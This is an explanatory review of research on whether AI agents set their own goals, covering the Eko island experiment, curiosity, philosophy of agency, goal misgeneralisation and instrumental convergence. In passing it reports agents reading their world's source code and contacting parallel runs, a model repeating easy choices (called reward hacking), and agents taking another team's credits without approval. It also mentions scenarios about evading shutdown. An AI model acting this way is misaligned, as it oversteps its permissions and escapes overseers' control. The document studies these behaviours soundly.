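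Twelve cubes make only two towers of five. To build more, an agent had to know that a hard enough impact from the rock creates new cubes. The researchers had built this effect into the island for agents to discover. With 13 agents in each group, a gap of at least 8 to 2 would arise by chance about one time in 25.

One inexperienced agent found this out during its hour. It built two towers, announced that it had reached the maximum, and went exploring. While carrying the rock, it noticed that a new cube had appeared, threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and went on to complete five towers.

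To check that the notes were responsible, the researchers erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files, then ran the edited and original versions five times each on every goal. Without its notes on making cubes, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other goals did not change. Agent 1 had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown mid-jump. Without that knowledge, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this. Another language model, GPT-5.5, had added the effect when it wrote the island's code.

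Erasing a note could also help. Agent 7 had recorded that it should stack blocks by throwing them, because placing them was unreliable. This was false, and its towers grew taller after the researchers erased the note. An agent that chooses its own activities can avoid the experience that would correct a mistaken belief. Agent 12 had labelled as "verified" its belief that jumping was useless for climbing, which probably explains why it stayed on the ground for 30 hours.

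These tests are good evidence that Eko's self-chosen activities taught it reusable skills, at least for the three agents whose notes the researchers edited. They don't show that free play teaches more than assigned practice would, because the comparison group had no practice. The evidence from SIMA 2's self-improvement in ASKA has the same weakness.

### Was Eko following an instruction to be curious?

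Eko had no task, but its files included a description of its character, with the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The file also described Eko as an agent that loves exploring and learning new things. A model trained to follow instructions could have treated this description as an assignment and acted out the character.

The researchers tested this by running five more agents on Opus 4.7 without the character file. They also cut the general prompt down to little more than where the agent's files were and how to reach the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities these agents took up, so the description of a curious character was probably not the main source of Eko's variety.

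But five agents are too few for this comparison to reveal a moderate difference, and counting kinds of activity from a fixed list doesn't measure how much time the agents spent on them or how inventive they were. The agents also still had a template for their notes, which suggested marking each claim as verified or as a hypothesis and noting what would confirm or refute it. This gave them a reason to run experiments even if nobody had described them as curious.

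The character file was not enough to produce the behaviour either. The researchers gave the same file and the full prompt to five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Both groups did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or editing their files. Each model ran in its own company's coding assistant, which may explain some of the difference.

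The automatic message is harder to dismiss than the character file, because Eko could choose what to do next but depended on outside help to keep going. The model frequently ended its turn as if it had finished, and the program prompted it to continue every time. Even with these prompts, Eko became less active and often fell into idle loops when a session ran for several hours without a reset.

### Agents with only a notebook

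An agent on an island can build things because it has cubes. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents almost nothing to act on. They could store notes, search them, and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. The prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs by what the agents mainly did:

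| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent began by recalling what it knew about how ants find food by following chemical trails. It then designed a search algorithm in which trails could repel as well as attract, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run code, so it traced the program step by step and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its notes instead, then replaced the prediction with a vaguer one that was easier to get right. All three Opus 4.1 agents turned to questions about their own identity and consciousness.

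Szeider interprets the consistency within some models as a stable tendency that comes from training. That is plausible, but Szeider ran each model only three times and set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, between 0 and 0.2 for all six. At such low values, a model often gives similar answers to the same prompt. Low temperature cannot be the whole explanation, however, since Grok 4 ran at 0 and did something different each time.

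The operator may also have influenced the results. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the system was for observing what an agent does when free to investigate whatever interests it. The models that wrote most about themselves also tended to converse more, with Opus 4.1 sending nearly eight messages per run and o3 fewer than one.

An agent's surroundings probably affect what it does without a task as much as the model does. Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy when it had only a notebook, while the later Opus 4.7 built towers and went bowling when it had an island. Both the model and the setting changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but an agent that can only write has little else to do.

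No agent in Szeider's runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is weak evidence of restraint because the agents had few tools. In early runs of the Eko experiment, before the researchers isolated each agent from the rest of the computer, some agents read the source code of their world. Others found parallel runs and began interacting with them.

### When the prompt asks for a task

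Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, required their agent to invent a task for itself at the start of each run. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and could list, read and write files. It had to write the task between two markers so that a program could extract the task and give it back to the agent to solve. The prompt also encouraged the agent to be curious and explore its surroundings.

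This agent's instructions required it to produce tasks, so which tasks it chose is more informative than the fact that it produced any. In several unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a palindrome checker and a converter from Celsius to Fahrenheit. These are standard programming exercises of the kind people usually give to such programs. The agent solved them well, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute its choice to how common these exercises are in the training data.

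It also sometimes failed to record that it had completed a task and proposed the same one again in the next run. It looked at nearby files only if the prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Users could steer it towards more original tasks, but it did not save their advice, so the effect soon disappeared. Nachkov and colleagues describe these results qualitatively. They tested one small model, so larger ones may well do better. Eko's agents kept much fuller records and often used them to avoid repetition. Agent 12, for example, reviewed its list of past drawings each hour and picked a shape that was missing.

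### How people and models choose between goals

Invented goals are hard to compare because each agent makes up different ones. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* avoids this problem with an alchemy game in which everyone chooses among the same six potions and guesses their recipes. The researchers ran each of five models 50 times. One was Centaur, which its developers trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate people.

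| | Chose the same potion again | Chose an easy potion | Success during free choice | Success in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 61% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 88% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 62% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 63% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and made that potion for the rest of the game. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited an easy way to get positive feedback. The term seems harsh, since nobody had told the model to learn the other recipes. If it treated each turn as a separate task, its choices made sense. People weren't told to learn the other recipes either, but most moved from potion to potion, and some went on to rehearse all six in a regular cycle. Among the models,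 Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to this pattern.

In all 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often chose the potion at the top of the list, and it usually kept choosing that potion despite failing to make it. Its share of easy potions looked similar to that of humans, but this mostly reflected which potion happened to be listed first.

The differences remained after several changes to the game. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or made-up words, most models made similar choices, though Claude succeeded more often with the acrobatic moves. Asking GPT-5 to reason before answering raised its success during free choice to 99%, but the model still repeated its previous choice of potion 98% of the time. GPT-5.4, a later model, played the game through the same website as the human players. It repeated its previous choice 84% of the time, often whether or not it had succeeded,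 so the text-only format does not explain why the models repeat themselves.

Another experiment used a game about filling fishing nets, in which players choose one kind of animal to collect and can switch if a better offer comes along. People tend to stick with their choice for too long. GPT-5 stuck with its choice even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the other 30. Centaur switched too readily.

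These results seem to conflict with the variety on the island, where the MIT researchers also ran agents on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found all four signs of play. Differences between the settings could explain this. In the alchemy game, the model answers the same question 144 times and sees a growing list of its earlier answers, which it can easily continue. Eko had a whole world to act on and notes on what it had already tried. A model's tendency to repeat itself in one setting therefore poorly predicts what it will do in another.

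### Does choosing activities amount to curiosity?

Language models can produce a wide variety of ideas without wanting to find anything out. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language model agents explore randomly rather than curiously. The weights of the model are fixed while it runs. Asking it for ten ideas instead of one, or raising the temperature, draws more samples from what it already knows. Drawing on older research into artificial curiosity, they set four requirements for a curious agent:

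- It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them.
- The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's context.

An agent that is curious in an open-ended way must also decide for itself what to investigate.

Language models do learn from their context. A model that has read about ten failed experiments will predict the result of the eleventh more accurately, even though its weights have not changed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this learning can satisfy the requirements to predict and to improve. But it does not make the agent choose actions in order to learn from them, and the improvement is lost when the context is cleared.

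Saving notes to a file only prevents forgetting. Voyager, for example, stores programs that worked in Minecraft, but nothing in it scores predictions about the game or sends the agent where those predictions are likely to improve. A system can still meet all four requirements without any change to the model's weights. The paper credits WorldLLM with this. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses in plain language, revises them as evidence comes in, and rewards actions whose results it predicted badly. The paper's argument is therefore narrower than its title suggests, since a language model with fixed weights can be part of a curious system.

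Eko meets some of these requirements at least some of the time. It kept notes, so what it learned survived the hourly resets. Agent 9 also chose an action for what it could learn from the result. It suspected that a thrown block inherits the thrower's speed, so it predicted that a block thrown by a falling agent would not rise as high as usual. It tried this and found that the block peaked 0.7 units lower than one thrown from the ground.

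Much of what Eko did was different. From its fifteenth hour, agent 9 arranged the same objects in a new pattern every hour, which probably taught it little about the island. Eko's investigations also sometimes led to wrong conclusions. It once concluded that the ring flew farther because of its aerodynamic shape, but the simulation has no aerodynamics, and Eko had compared measurements taken under different conditions.

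Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing whether an agent prefers the most informative of several actions that are equally useful for its task. Such a test would help settle the question, but the island experiments did not include one, so they have not shown that Eko is generally curious.

However, an agent doesn't have to be curious to set goals. The household robot that picked sentences at random met the minimum definition of an autotelic agent without any interest in learning. An agent might prefer some goals to others out of curiosity, but it could equally prefer activities because they are easy, familiar or pretty.

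### Exploring before a task

Training may be one reason language models explore less than they could. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye and colleagues placed agents in three text-based worlds, with up to 100 steps to explore before receiving any task. They measured the share of places, objects and possible actions each agent discovered. Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% on average, but only 18.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks. For another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 22.2% to 12.6%. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent looked around once and declared itself finished without having touched anything.

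Such training doesn't always stifle exploration. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable commercial model that has presumably had plenty of training on tasks, discovered 89.5%. The decline in the small models may come from training them on a narrow set of tasks with no other reward.

Ye and colleagues found a remedy that supports this explanation. In one of every six training attempts, they had the agent explore and rewarded it for the share of the world it discovered. Qwen3-4B then completed 77.2% of its tasks, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. When it could explore before each task, it completed 79.5%. The same chance to explore did not help the agent trained only on tasks, which completed 73.5%.

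The study adds to the island experiment, which compared practice with no practice, by showing that an agent can learn to explore and that poor exploration can be worse than none. It provides less evidence about whether agents set their own goals. Ye and colleagues describe the exploration as free of goals, but they prompted the agent with "Your goal is to fully understand the environment through systematic exploration," and code they supplied determined which discoveries counted.

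### What "no task" means

All of these prompts encouraged or required the agent to act. Szeider told the agents that they could do what they wanted, but also that they were designed for continuous exploration and "must proactively choose what to explore". Nachkov and colleagues required a task, and the alchemy game required a choice of potion. In the island experiment, a program asked even the agents without a character file to continue whenever they stopped.

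One could say, then, that the agents were following a very broad instruction. On this view, climbing the Spire was a subgoal of exploring, and the agents would have no reason to climb if nobody wanted them to explore. The researchers tested part of this in the island experiment by removing the description of Eko as curious. The agents kept up a similar range of activities, so their choice of activity, at least, did not depend on that description. But the researchers never removed the request to keep going, so all the activities could still have been subgoals of fulfilling that request.

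An agent that has to be prompted to continue can still count as setting its own goals. IMAGINE doesn't start itself either, because its program draws a new goal at the beginning of every episode. Eko is harder to judge because it was prompted in words, and its model had been trained at length to follow such prompts.

To test whether the agents would start activities without being asked, researchers could put the same agents on the same island, tell them that they may stop whenever they like, and send no further messages. If the agents still built and climbed for hours, they would be starting activities as well as choosing them. Agents often tried to end their turns and fell into idle loops in long sessions, which suggests that many would soon stop. In the existing studies, "no task" means that people asked for activity and left its content open. Language models can then set detailed goals,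 some of which they pursue for hours and learn from, but these studies do not show that they would begin without being asked.

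## Are goals the agent's own if its designers wrote the rule that produces them?

An agent that picks all of its own goals still does so using a rule that people wrote or a model that people trained. A sceptic can therefore object that the agent doesn't really set goals. On this view, its designers gave it one goal, and everything else it pursues is a step towards that goal.

Nachkov and colleagues concede part of this about their own agent, which had to invent a task in every run. They write that no system is absolutely open-ended, because its implementation or prompt always constrains the goals it can generate.

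### The fixed-rule objection

Take the household robot in its third version, which mostly practises whatever it is getting better at. Its goal in episode $t$ is

$$g_t = F(h_t, \xi_t)$$

where $F$ is the learning-progress formula, $h_t$ is the robot's record of successes and failures, and $\xi_t$ is a random draw. The objection has three steps:

1. The developers wrote $F$, and nothing the robot learns can change it.
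2. $F$ favours goals on which the robot is making progress, so the robot's real goal is to make progress, and wiping the table is only a means to that.
3. A means gets its value from its end, so the goals that $F$ selects are no more the robot's own than $F$ is.

The first step is correct. It shows that the standard of preference, one of the five parts of goal-setting, comes from outside the robot.

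The second step has some support, since the robot mostly stops wiping the table once its success rate levels off. But the robot doesn't represent progress as something to bring about. Its policy has an input for "wipe the table" but none for "make progress", and it earns reward when the table is clean, whether or not its success rate is rising. A robot with the goal of making progress might let a skill decay on purpose and then relearn it, because the formula counts changes in both directions. The household robot cannot plan this. "Make progress" describes a pattern in its choices, but it isn't a goal in the sense of an encoding paired with a test of success.

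The third step fails more clearly, because $F$ does not determine the goals by itself. Two robots with the same formula will practise different things in different kitchens. If a robot chooses each goal from forty sentences, there are about $10^{16}$ possible sequences for its first ten goals, and the developers don't choose among them.

Goals don't become the robot's own just because its developers can't predict them. The second version, which draws sentences at random, is even harder to predict, but nothing it has done or learned explains why it drew one sentence rather than another. The third version's goals do depend on its history.

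Another problem with the objection is that it applies to people too, because anything whose choices have causes follows a fixed rule at some level. For a language model agent, $F$ could be the frozen weights and $h_t$ everything in its context. A physicist could in principle write down an $F$ for a person. If an inherited rule were enough to make every goal someone else's, nobody would have goals of their own. A sceptic who denies only that machines have their own goals therefore needs an objection to the rule other than its origin.

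### Did people choose their basic motives?

People don't choose the motives they are born with, such as liking sweet food or disliking pain. But if someone takes up the cello, we call that their own goal, even if it grew out of such motives. The usual reply is that the robot cannot change its formula the way people can revise their motives.

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada doubts that a reinforcement learner can revise what matters most to it. Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where the cheese is. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always go for the cheese. Learning can't change this preference, because the reward function is the standard the agent learns by. Adding randomness would make the agent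 less predictable but wouldn't solve the problem.

An autotelic agent uses a different reward function for each goal. Sripada considers a similar design, in which a higher-order reward function selects among lower-order ones, and replies that someone still had to specify the higher-order function in advance. In the household robot, $F$ plays this role, although the policy receives no reward for learning progress.

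Sripada concludes that reinforcement learners cannot truly be morally responsible for what they do. Moral responsibility is a stronger notion than having goals of one's own. The conclusion would also apply to people if people are reinforcement learners, which Sripada calls an open empirical question. The argument therefore doesn't give the sceptic a way to separate machines from people. If our revisions also depend on a standard we never chose, we differ from the robot in how much we can revise, but like the robot, we didn't choose where we started.

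A fixed standard can leave a lot open, as one of Sripada's examples shows. Nobody is born a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. On this account, people are born with a basis for forming attachments, such as enjoying the company of their father and friends and admiring athletic skill. That may lead a child in Detroit to support the Lions, but the same child would probably support another team in another city. It would be strange to say that the desire for the Lions to win belongs to evolution and not to the fan.

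The robot's developers are in a similar position if they fixed the formula without knowing what it would select. But developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. If they had studied the kitchen and chosen a formula because it would lead the robot to wipe the table, the goal would be much more theirs.

Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, offers a different reason not to focus on origins. He argues that we stop holding people responsible when, for example, they are deluded or lack any moral sense, but never because we have concluded that their behaviour was determined in a way that all behaviour might be. By this standard, the household robot isn't responsible for what it does, because it has no sense of obligation or guilt, not because someone else wrote its formula.

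### Endorsing one's own motives

A motive that a person didn't choose may still become their own if they endorse it. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) develops this idea by distinguishing first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

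Frankfurt imagines two addicts who both give in to their craving every time. One hates the addiction and wants to act on the desire to abstain, while the other never considers which desire to act on. Frankfurt calls the second kind of agent a wanton, which can reason well about how to get what it wants but doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

The learning-progress formula is a little like a second-order volition in that it settles which goal will move the robot. But the unwilling addict has a view about which desire should win, and can hold it even when another desire wins. The robot has no view that could conflict with the formula in this way, so it cannot practise stacking plates while preferring to be an agent that practises something else. If the robot has desires at all, it is a wanton. To be more than that, it would need an attitude towards its own standard, such as a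 preference for being guided less by progress and more by what its users need.

Frankfurt doesn't require agents to create their own motives. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain this with the case of a willing addict, who is delighted to be addicted. This addict would have the craving even without welcoming it, but Frankfurt holds that the addict takes the drug freely. By the same reasoning, a formula written by developers could become the robot's own if the robot endorsed it.

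But the developers could write the endorsement too. The Pomona notes raise the question of whether it matters how a person's desires came to agree with each other. Philosophers often test this with a brainwashing case. Beth is brainwashed into sharing the values of her hard-working colleague Ann, and then stays late to review a manuscript. Her psychology now matches Ann's in every relevant way, yet many people feel that Ann is responsible for her long hours and Beth is not. Some philosophers conclude that the history of a motive matters. Matheson defends the opposite view in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, arguing that an agent owns a mental state if that state is part of a coherent set of psychological states or partly grounded in one.

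The historical view seems to imply that the robot's goals are not its own, but the comparison with Beth is imperfect. The brainwashers replaced values Beth already had, whereas a newly built robot, like an infant, has no earlier values to replace.

In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters describes another problem with Frankfurt's theory. It treats higher-order desires as having more authority than the desires they are about, but seems unable to explain why. A similar problem would arise if developers added a component to the robot that ranked possible selection rules. The robot could then evaluate its selection rules, but only with another formula that it had been given.

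### Could a machine change its final goal?

Roboticists usually call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, even if its purpose is fixed. *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019) contrasts this with Kant's idea of autonomy as giving oneself the law, which includes deciding one's own goal. An agent with a permanently fixed goal can't be autonomous in Kant's sense.

Totschnig opposes the common view that a rational machine would never change its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes the account of rationality behind this view, in which an agent always tries to maximise its expected utility. Such an agent judges every action by its current goal, and giving up that goal would usually make achieving it less likely.

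Totschnig replies that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well change its final goal. It could, for instance, come to understand the goal differently. A machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible would have to decide whether a piece of bent wire still counts as a paper clip once it had used up all the paper in the world. The household robot's fifth version changed a goal in this way when it began to accept a fruit bowl on a tidy table, although the goal kept its wording.

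The machine might also decide that its goal is not worth pursuing. If it understood that people make paper clips for a purpose, it might look for the value behind its own goal and, finding none, abandon it.

This second possibility is more doubtful, because it assumes that a judgement about value can change what motivates the machine. Sripada gives a counterexample in which an agent is rewarded for doing whatever serves its selfish interests. The agent may conclude through reasoning that deceiving others is wrong, but this conclusion will not affect its motivation.

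Totschnig and Sripada disagree about whether an agent's motives are separate from its understanding of the world. The two are clearly separate in agents like CURIOUS, where the selection formula is code that training never modifies, so nothing the agent discovers can alter it. They are harder to separate in a language model agent, because the same network interprets what the agent reads and chooses what it does. One of the agents on the simulated island tightened its rules for what counted as juggling. That changed its test of success, but it doesn't show that the agent changed whatever made it prefer juggling to other activities.

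Totschnig argues only that full autonomy is possible, and did not suggest that anyone could build such a machine in 2019.

### Agents that have something to lose

A learning agent might lack goals of its own for a simpler reason, which is that nothing happens to it if it fails. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality:** the system defines its own boundary and doesn't depend on an observer to draw one.
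- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system actively adjusts how it interacts with its environment.
- **Normativity:** it does so according to norms that come from its own organisation.

Bacteria that swim towards food meet all three conditions. A bacterium continually rebuilds itself and its membrane, and it falls apart if it stops finding food. Finding food is therefore good for the bacterium, whatever anyone else thinks. A person with Parkinson's tremors is an individual and the source of the movements, but the tremors don't serve any of the person's own norms, so they are not actions. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits according to its own norms, but the mother is acting, not the kitten.

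The household robot fails the first and third conditions. Its developers decided which parts belong to it and what counts as success, and repeatedly failing to thread a needle does not damage it. Giving it a battery that it must recharge would not be enough. If the battery ran out, the robot would stop moving, but its parts would stay intact and someone could restart it later.

Barandiaran and colleagues accept that social norms can originate outside the individual, provided that individuals internalise them and that success or failure affects them in some way. They also do not limit agency to living things. Their complaint about the robot would be that following its formula does nothing to keep it in existence, rather than that someone else wrote the formula. Requiring a system to help keep itself in existence is demanding, and seems better suited to explaining why anything matters to the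 system than to identifying who chose a particular goal. A bacterium meets this requirement, but it cannot choose between two projects as the robot can.

Other philosophers require much less. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, in which the system learns from correct answers, are not. Both kinds learn which outputs to produce for which inputs, but reinforcement learning is also sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they help to bring about. For example, an image classifier learns to output "cup" because that is the correct label, whereas a robot trained by reinforcement learning learns to close its gripper because doing so leads to holding the cup.

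According to Butlin, an instruction follower can be an agent just as much as an autotelic system can, because both learn from the results of their actions. An agent in this sense can get all of its goals from someone else.

### One goal sampler, two boundaries

The household robot's goal sampler, the program that draws its next goal, can count as part of its environment or as part of the robot. In the earlier example with three goals, it picked "stack the plates" 84% of the time and otherwise tried the lamp or the needle. The probability that the robot pursues goal $g$ and begins with action $a$ is

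$$P(g, a \mid s, h) = p(g \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid s, g)$$

where $s$ is the state of the kitchen and $h$ is the robot's record. Moving the boundary changes nothing in this equation. It only changes whether the first factor describes the agent or its surroundings.

| | Sampler counted as environment | Sampler counted as agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives | the state of the kitchen and a goal | the state of the kitchen and its record |
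| The agent chooses | arm movements | a goal, then arm movements |
| The 84% describes | how often this goal arrives | how often the agent chooses this goal |
| To earn the most reward, the agent should | succeed at whatever goal arrives | always choose the easiest goal |

The last row shows why the choice of boundary matters. The robot succeeds 96% of the time with the lamp, 55% with the plates and never with the needle, so it reaches about 55% of the goals it draws. If the sampler is part of the environment, the robot can raise that average only by getting better at the tasks, but if the sampler is part of the agent, the robot could reach 96% immediately by always choosing the lamp. Its actual choices would then make sense only if it had some standard other than reward, such as learning progress. Abel and colleagues note more generally that even the optimal policy can depend on where one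 draws the boundary.

Counting the sampler as part of the agent doesn't answer the fixed-rule objection, however. This also makes the formula part of the agent, but the developers still wrote it. The agent can therefore generate a goal internally using a rule that its developers chose.

Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions also depends on which causes we choose to include as variables. The robot's goals change if we vary its history and keep the formula fixed, so its history explains them. They also change if we keep the history fixed and replace learning progress with novelty, so the developers' choice explains them too. Defenders of autotelic agents focus on the history and sceptics on the developers' choice. Since both explanations are true, neither side can refute the other by describing the mechanism in more detail.

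### What behaviour can reveal

We cannot tell where an agent's goals come from by watching what it does, and we may not even be able to tell what they are. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees. We could say its goal is to set the room to 20 degrees, just as we could say a rock's goal is to roll downhill. The same problem arises mathematically, because a reward function that gives zero for everything makes all behaviours equally good and is therefore consistent with any of them. To infer a more informative goal, researchers have to add an assumption, for example that simpler explanations are more likely.

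MacDermott and colleagues (2024) and Everitt and colleagues (2025) published measures of goal-directedness, which estimate how strongly a system's behaviour serves a goal. Such measures could help distinguish a robot that is trying to stack plates from one that is moving them at random. But if a robot that was given this goal by its user and a robot that selected it followed the same policy, any measure based only on their movements would give them the same score.

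An experimenter could tell the two robots apart by testing which changes affect each one. Asking for a clean table instead would change only what the first robot does. Editing the record of past successes and failures, or replacing the learning-progress formula, would change only what the second robot selects. The formula's effect shows that the second robot's goals still depend on a choice its developers made.

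## Does following given goals make an agent controllable?

A user can change what the first household robot does by asking for a clean table instead of a washed cup. But an agent that pursues only the goals people give it is under their control only if it has learned the goal its instruction states, uses means its users would accept, and keeps to the goal over a long run. Experiments have found agents that fail each of these conditions.

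### When the learned goal is not the stated goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

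The reward function was correct, because it rewarded only getting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes such cases from goal misspecification, where people give a system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for what they want. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so the rewards could not favour the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, an agent trained there may pursue the wrong one elsewhere while remaining fully capable.

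It is also hard to guess which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In their mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were consistent enough that, in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach more often.

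More varied training helps. In CoinRun, misgeneralisation fell sharply once the coin lay in a random place in just 2% of training levels. If such levels are much rarer, ordinary training may not correct the agent, because it maximises average reward. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the right then loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines training that minimises the agent's worst regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level $\ell$ and the agent's own:

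$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\ell}\,\left[V^{*}(\ell) - V^{\pi}(\ell)\right]$$

The agent that always runs right has high regret on the odd level, however rare that level is. The paper proves that an agent can misgeneralise its goal while approximately maximising average reward, but not while approximately minimising worst-case regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods misgeneralised less than standard training, although they did not always find the policy described by the theory. The training program must also be able to produce a level where the two goals require different behaviour.

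### When the instruction itself is clear

Stating the goal in words doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompt that told the language model Gopher to give the answer to a sum once it knew all the values. The prompt included ten example dialogues about sums with two unknown values, in which the model asked the user for the values and then gave the answer. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" Every example had included questions, and Gopher behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one before answering.

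Recent robot policies make the same kind of mistake. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies that take instructions in ordinary language. With the usual instructions, each policy completed at least 98% of a set of simulated tasks that each involved picking up one of several objects. The researchers then changed only the instruction, naming a different object that the robot could see and reach.

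| Policy | Setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the old target |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The most likely explanation for these results is that the policies learned to rely on the instruction only where the scene didn't already show which task to do. They did use language on a set of tasks that share the same scene, where replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 11.7%. The policies had also registered the new instruction, because simple classifiers could tell from their internal activity which object it named. Unfamiliar objects don't explain the results, since the simulated training data included all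 of them.

Ordinary success rates can hide an agent's failure to follow instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that received them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that picked up the salad dressing even when its instruction was "xxx". In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), researchers asked π0.5 for an object they had moved. The policy's attention followed the object to its new position, but the arm mostly reached for where it had been in training, much as the CoinRun agents ran to where the coin used to be.

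### When the instruction leaves the means open

Even an agent that has learned the right goal has to decide how to reach it. An instruction such as "Keep the service running" leaves open whether the agent may spend another team's budget. The agent chooses subgoals to settle how it will proceed. Some subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring money and computing power, would help with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that capable agents will therefore tend to pursue them whatever their final goal. If the thesis is correct, an agent given a harmless goal could still adopt harmful subgoals.

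*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models for this behaviour on seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service. It could reduce the service's use of resources and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

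Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rules permitted it in a quarter of the runs, so the rate of actual violations was probably lower. Two of the ten models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The risk was therefore greatest when an agent could not finish its task by permitted means.

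Reinforcement learning doesn't always strengthen these tendencies. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters during its training on 76 written scenarios about, for example, evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of answers with instrumental reasoning rose from 25.0% after initial fine-tuning to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. They also cite a philosophical objection to the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with different goals may well favour different intermediate steps.

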